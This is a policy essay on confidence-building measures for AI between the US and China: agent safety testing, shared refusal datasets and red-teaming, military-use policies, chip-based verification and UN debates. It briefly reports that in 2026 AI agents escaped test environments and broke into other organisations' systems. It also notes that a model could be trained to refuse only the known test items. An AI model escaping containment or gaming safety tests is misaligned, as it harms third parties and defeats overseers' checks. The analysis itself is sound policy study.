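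According to UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the two models tested as agents behaved safely in at most about 57% of tests in any language, and the other in at most about 35%. The best results in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks were around 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the datasets were limited, so the comparison is only a rough indication that agents are harder to make safe. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) reported that agents had trouble handling sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, and that automated and human graders sometimes disagreed. It then ran a further test of data leaks with its South Korean counterpart.

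These results aren't reassuring about the technology, but like shared incident reports, they could make a rival's claim of an accident easier to believe.

None of these exercises appears to have included a Chinese developer or institute, but the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing is meant to cover testing methods. The United States has also suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. That would be easier to arrange than joint testing, but each government would again depend on what the other side's companies chose to disclose.

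### Sharing datasets and evaluations

Companies can also share their test materials. Shoker and colleagues focus on refusals, where a model declines to answer because the answer could cause harm. If several companies used the same set of dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they could compare how reliably their models refuse. Small companies that can't afford many outside experts would benefit most. A foreign government could learn that companies on both sides were trying to keep the same knowledge from terrorists.

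American arms-export rules make it harder for American and Chinese companies to share red-teaming data. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict what people may tell foreigners about items on the US Munitions List, which includes some technologies with civilian uses. Many companies avoid the problem by red teaming only with information that the rules don't control. A shared dataset would probably also contain only such information, and so would leave out some of the most sensitive material.

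Refusals also cover only dangers that people already know about. If a model discovered a new toxic compound, no existing dataset would contain a request for it. Shoker and colleagues therefore argue for sharing datasets early. Datasets of public but hard-to-find information carry a fairly low risk today, but sharing could become riskier if models start to make more biochemical discoveries themselves.

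A shared test can lose its value once everyone has a copy. Bucknall and colleagues describe concerns that models score too well on benchmarks when their training data overlaps with the test questions. A company that wanted to impress a rival government could train its model on the shared requests, and the model might then refuse all of them but still answer similar ones. Keeping the questions secret would help, and early experiments suggest that testers can run an evaluation without revealing its data.

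### Can companies share safety work without sharing capability?

Shoker and colleagues assume that disclosures and joint tests can reassure rival governments. They distinguish a language model's capabilities, such as explaining nuclear physics, from its safety measures, such as refusing to give details of bomb-building. A company could explain how it trained the model to refuse without teaching anyone more about nuclear physics.

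Other safety work is harder to separate from work that makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues, including Robert Trager, who also co-wrote the workshop proceedings, point to training on human feedback, which can make models both safer and more capable. Evaluation has a similar problem, because testers try to get the best performance out of a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and their methods can be useful to developers. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their reasoning models. A precise test for a dangerous ability could also help someone trying to create that ability by showing whether they were making progress.

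Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas in which rivals might cooperate. They ask whether cooperation in each area could advance AI in general, help one side catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm.

| Area | Example | A main risk | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
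| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States push for standards that favour their own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it for harmful work or installs a backdoor | Harder |
| Evaluations | Running joint tests of dangerous abilities | Testers reveal sensitive knowledge or ways to improve a model | Harder |

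The authors judged these risks without measuring them, but their reasoning is persuasive. It also suggests that some of the workshop's measures suit rivals much better than others. Watermarks and provenance records count as verification mechanisms. A common format for system cards would presumably be a protocol, and it could build on voluntary safety commitments, since several leading Chinese developers have signed some of their own. Joint red teaming and shared evaluations belong to one of the harder areas, even though Shoker and colleagues rely on red teaming to make system cards believable.

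Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could still work together on some evaluations. American and Chinese testers could start by checking whether a model produces false or biased content, since those tests reveal little about weapons or cyber operations. That would be good practice, but it wouldn't answer a defence ministry's most important questions.

In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy by giving the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted to prevent an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away weapons secrets. A public set of questions that a chatbot should refuse probably meets the same conditions, but the best method for measuring how well a model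 can hack probably doesn't.

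## What are the main objections, and can such measures replace a treaty?

The workshop's participants expected that, even when rivals had something they could safely share, it would be hard to find someone to organise the exchange and to give both sides a reason to join. Few published critiques seem to address the proceedings by name. The wider objections mostly come from people writing about CBMs, arms control or the AI industry in general.

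### Obstacles the participants named

Developers know much more about their models than the officials who would have to negotiate over them. Shoker and colleagues add that diplomacy moves more slowly than the technology, so officials could agree on measures for models that are already out of date. Participants wanted more frank meetings between technologists and policymakers, which until then had been sporadic and dependent on volunteers. Meetings would help, but officials also need the power to get information from companies. The reporting laws passed since 2023 give them some of that power.

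Nobody has agreed on who would run the measures, either. Participants' suggestions ranged from new offices inside existing agencies, such as the US Office of Science and Technology Policy, to international institutions that would oversee compliance and distribute benefits. Two breakout groups separately brought up an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Shoker and colleagues call the analogy "potentially problematic" but don't explain why. One likely reason is that nuclear inspectors track physical material that is hard to produce, whereas anyone who has a model's files can copy them. National offices have a different weakness, because China is unlikely to share its incident reports with a US government office.

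Some states may also see nothing to gain. A weaker state may fear that a measure would put it at a further disadvantage, and the United States and China don't need the shared data that participants considered offering. Shoker and colleagues concede that this could make intrusive monitoring politically impossible in the near term. They refer readers to research on why states join arms-control agreements but don't design an incentive themselves.

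Offering weaker states training may work better than offering them data. Puscas reports that at a May 2024 workshop for UN member states, several delegates wanted help building expertise, including for countries that don't develop AI. This would cost the leading powers little, but they probably need a different motive to take part themselves, such as fear of each other's accidents.

### Soldiers and companies

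When a government gives notice of a military exercise, its neighbour can check the notice by counting the tanks, and the government commands the forces involved. An AI company's disclosure has neither advantage. The company can publish its model's intended use, but its government has made no commitment, and a military customer may use the model for something else.

A rival would struggle to tell civilian uses of AI from military ones. Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the workshop's proceedings, analyses this problem in *The GPT Dilemma* using the idea of distinguishability, meaning how easily other states can tell the two apart. A model that answers customers' questions can also analyse intelligence, and the same chips can simulate the climate or a military campaign. As a rough measure, Hickey suggests the ratio *y*/*x*, where *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian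 capabilities and *y* is the resulting percentage improvement in military ones. If the ratio is close to 1, a rival has to treat almost every commercial advance as a military one.

In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models weren't reliable enough for much military work. If it rises, even honest company disclosures will become less reassuring, because an accurate system card for a powerful commercial model would describe something that a rival military has good reason to fear.

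Companies' policies on military use could, in principle, supply some of the missing promise. Sarah Shoker, the first author of the proceedings, led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and left the company in June 2025. In early 2026, Shoker wrote in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the leading companies have no coherent policies on the subject, and that their rules are vague and change often, which lets executives keep their options open. The essay doesn't mention the workshop, but it suggests that a foreign government shouldn't rely on these policies.

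When Shoker joined OpenAI in 2021, the company prohibited all military use. It dropped the ban in 2024 and replaced it with rules that gave little detail. In February 2026, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial using OpenAI's open models would have to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker points out that whether the trial complied depends on how one reads the policy. A tool that turns spoken orders into digital commands may or may not count as part of a weapon.

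OpenAI then accepted the Pentagon's wording, which allows "all lawful purposes", but said that nobody would use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker expected the word "direct" to allow the use of OpenAI's models elsewhere in such a system. Anthropic had resisted the "lawful purposes" wording, but Shoker thought Dario Amodei remained open to some fully autonomous weapons once the technology was reliable enough. A Chinese officer would learn very little from these positions about what an American drone might do next year.

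The best reply is that companies have built confidence in other fields where governments stopped making progress. Puscas reports that talks on CBMs for outer space stalled as states tried to balance transparency against national security. Commercial operators wanted to protect their investments, so they worked out their own best practices, which were in effect "unofficial CBMs".

AI companies have a similar interest in learning about accidents and misuse, so the precedent is encouraging for incident sharing. It is less encouraging for military use, because a company has little reason to tell a foreign army how its own government uses a model. Any promise about military use has to come from the government. Hickey wants states to go further and limit particular weapons platforms instead of models.

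### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) objects more broadly to the industry's role. It starts from risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly what people already accept from everyday life. Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and let society's representatives decide which to accept.

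Nobody has settled on such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have therefore taken over the decision and use a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. They also accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms such as "red-teaming" from established fields and weakening their definitions.

They criticize the industry in general, but their criticism matters for the workshop's proposals. Companies helped write the proceedings, which rely heavily on red teaming. A foreign official might assume that a red-teamed military system had passed tests like those engineers require for aircraft, when some experts had only spent a few weeks testing it with prompts.

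A defender of CBMs could answer that the measures don't need to settle what risk is acceptable. A state can hear about its neighbour's military exercise without approving of it, and a government can use a published test result to interpret an accident even if it thinks nobody should have deployed the system. This argument holds fairly well for system cards but less well for incident sharing, because whoever defines an "incident" also decides which failures other countries hear about. Lawmakers in the EU and California have written their own definitions, which is a good sign, even if California's is narrow.

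### Cyber risks and absent rivals

Shoker and colleagues said they left out cyber risks because the topic deserved its own forum and others were already working on it. Lawyers had produced the Tallinn Manuals on how international law applies to cyber operations, NATO had made announcements about what counts as cyberwar, and UN experts were developing norms for states. Leaving out cyber risks was reasonable in 2023, but it is harder to defend now, because in 2026 AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems, causing incidents that involved both AI and cyber risks.

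Cyber diplomats had already done useful groundwork. In 2013 the OSCE's members agreed to share lists of their national terms, because they had no common vocabulary, and they later named contact points. In 2021 UN experts recommended that states compare how they classify incidents by scale and seriousness. A UN working group added a global directory of contacts and table-top exercises to practise using it. Washington and Beijing could borrow from all of this for their new incident channel, but they would have to adapt it, since someone who answers calls about hacking normally assumes that a person ordered the attack.

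The absence of Chinese institutions from the author list is harder to assess because some participants were anonymous, and a Chinese expert may have been among them. Chinese participation matters because, as Puscas writes, states need to develop the procedures behind a CBM jointly for them to build trust. For example, Shoker and colleagues explained the PLA's unanswered hotline with researchers' comments, citing an article in the *Christian Science Monitor*. A Chinese officer at the workshop might have given a different explanation.

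On the other hand, Beijing agreed to an incident channel in 2026, so the idea's American origin evidently did not make it unacceptable. Lonergan notes that China had warned in an official 2021 paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. The two governments therefore shared the general concern before the workshop. Chinese participants would probably have been most useful on details such as who should answer a call and what would justify one. No such details of the channel are public yet.

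### Promises that are hard to check

The short passage on verification in the proceedings says that parties can agree on empirical methods for checking compliance. It gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory. It also lists three treaties, on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, that supposedly include third-party verification.

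The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification regime after decades of negotiation, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They give three reasons, all of which apply to AI: both governments and private companies are involved, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the research has civilian as well as military uses.

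The Biological Weapons Convention has CBMs, so it is a useful test of how well voluntary reports work without inspections. Governments fill in forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks, biological defence research and vaccine plants. According to Puscas, they have submitted few forms, and not consistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger problem. Some may declare no major changes despite big advances in their biotech industries. Others make honest mistakes because their agencies don't coordinate, and a form that contradicts public information can create the suspicion it was supposed to remove. Critics have also warned that the forms could become outdated as science advances, which would presumably happen faster with AI.

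Checking AI is difficult for technical reasons as well. Hickey compares it with checking compliance with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted missiles, read serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. An inspector who examined a drone could not be sure it would run the same model a week later, because its owner could change the software. Hickey suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", in which states would test each other's models, beginning with allies.

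Shoker and colleagues observe that efforts to control AI have focused on hardware because software spreads easily. They doubt that export controls on chips will be enough, given better algorithms and openly available models. Chips might still help with verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a proposed security processor that would let a chip's owner prove what the chip had been doing. Since rivals wouldn't trust each other's designs, each side could supply one processor, and the chip would lock if their results differed.

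Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of new chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, and a cheater had slipped in 1,000 compromised chips, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With 100 compromised chips, the chance falls to about 10%. The plan has other safeguards, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that smuggling a powerful model out of the system might take just one compromised device. This suggests that rivals could verify large training runs much more easily than small-scale use.

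### The dispute at the United Nations

Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have disagreed about whether CBMs should come before a treaty, after it or instead of it. In 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, insisted that CBMs must not substitute for binding law. Pakistan argued in March 2023 that CBMs have meaning only alongside binding rules, which they complement but don't replace. Türkiye wanted a step-by-step approach that gave CBMs priority. The UK said a treaty could not adequately meet the need for CBMs, and that states would still need them to put a treaty into practice.

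Some of these positions may have changed since. Puscas observes that what states say about CBMs tends to match what they already want from the talks. That is reason to be a little suspicious, because a government that dislikes binding limits can support CBMs while giving up little and call it progress. Still, the UK has a point whatever its motives, because a ban on some weapons wouldn't settle whom a commander should call when a permitted one misfires. Shoker and colleagues describe CBMs as accompanying UN talks, which is compatible with both Pakistan's position and the UK's.

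UNIDIR asked states about specific measures at its May 2024 workshop. Delegates scored each one from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. These are some of the average scores that Puscas reports:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Hold military dialogues on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
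| Agree on principles for high-risk or unacceptable uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold exchanges between national experts on AI safety | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international mechanism for AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Set up a UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates were more receptive to dialogue than to new institutions, which is a bad sign for an "IAEA for AI". Puscas suggests that some states feared duplicating existing work or lacked the staff for another forum. Agreed principles scored highest of these proposals for impact but only 3.2 for acceptability, perhaps because they would involve a political commitment.

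These numbers support only tentative conclusions. The delegates came from every UN regional group, but they were a small, selected group, and UNIDIR warned that a larger one might have answered differently. Gaps of one or two tenths could easily be due to chance. The delegates also rated UNIDIR's own list, so the survey did not directly measure their views on system cards, watermarks or most of the workshop's other ideas.

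### Do CBMs build trust or follow it?

Even the military record leaves it unclear whether CBMs produce trust. In 1996, two decades after Helsinki, Marie-France Desjardins's *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* still had a chapter called "In search of a theory". The Soviet Union accepted inspections at Stockholm only after its own position had changed, which suggests that the political change came first. The 1963 hotline is better evidence for CBMs, because two governments that deeply distrusted each other set it up soon after a crisis between them. But a hotline requires very little trust. If the more demanding measures become possible only once relations improve, the United States and China may not get them until the need is less urgent.

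Treaties face a similar problem. Fujimoto and Benz mention critics who argue that arms control can expose a state's weaknesses or does nothing to change conflicting interests. Binding agreements also end. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Can a treaty wait?

Fujimoto and Benz write that the timing for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want AI to do for their security. They present CBMs as another tool that governments can use before they are ready for a treaty.

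The main problem is that a treaty may get harder to write in the meantime. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. The plan it considers would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power. States would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict some research and let rivals verify all of this.

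Better algorithms would steadily weaken such a ban. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, it would take about 40 chips after five years at the slow end of that range. At the fast end, it would take about three chips after two years, too few for any inspector to find. Developers may also train a dangerous model before any treaty exists, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

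These estimates vary enormously, and Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. But the argument shows why CBMs can't replace a treaty if the goal is to limit what states and companies build. None of the workshop's seven measures would slow the spread of chips or stop a training run. They could still help prevent a war over a misunderstanding, with or without a treaty.

CBMs could also prepare the way for binding limits, as the Helsinki measures did for inspections. Barnett proposes that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. This would build some of the trust needed for verification and help each side judge when restraint was urgent. The proposal goes well beyond the workshop's list, which does not cover data centres and would reveal unreleased models only if their developers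 chose to share them.
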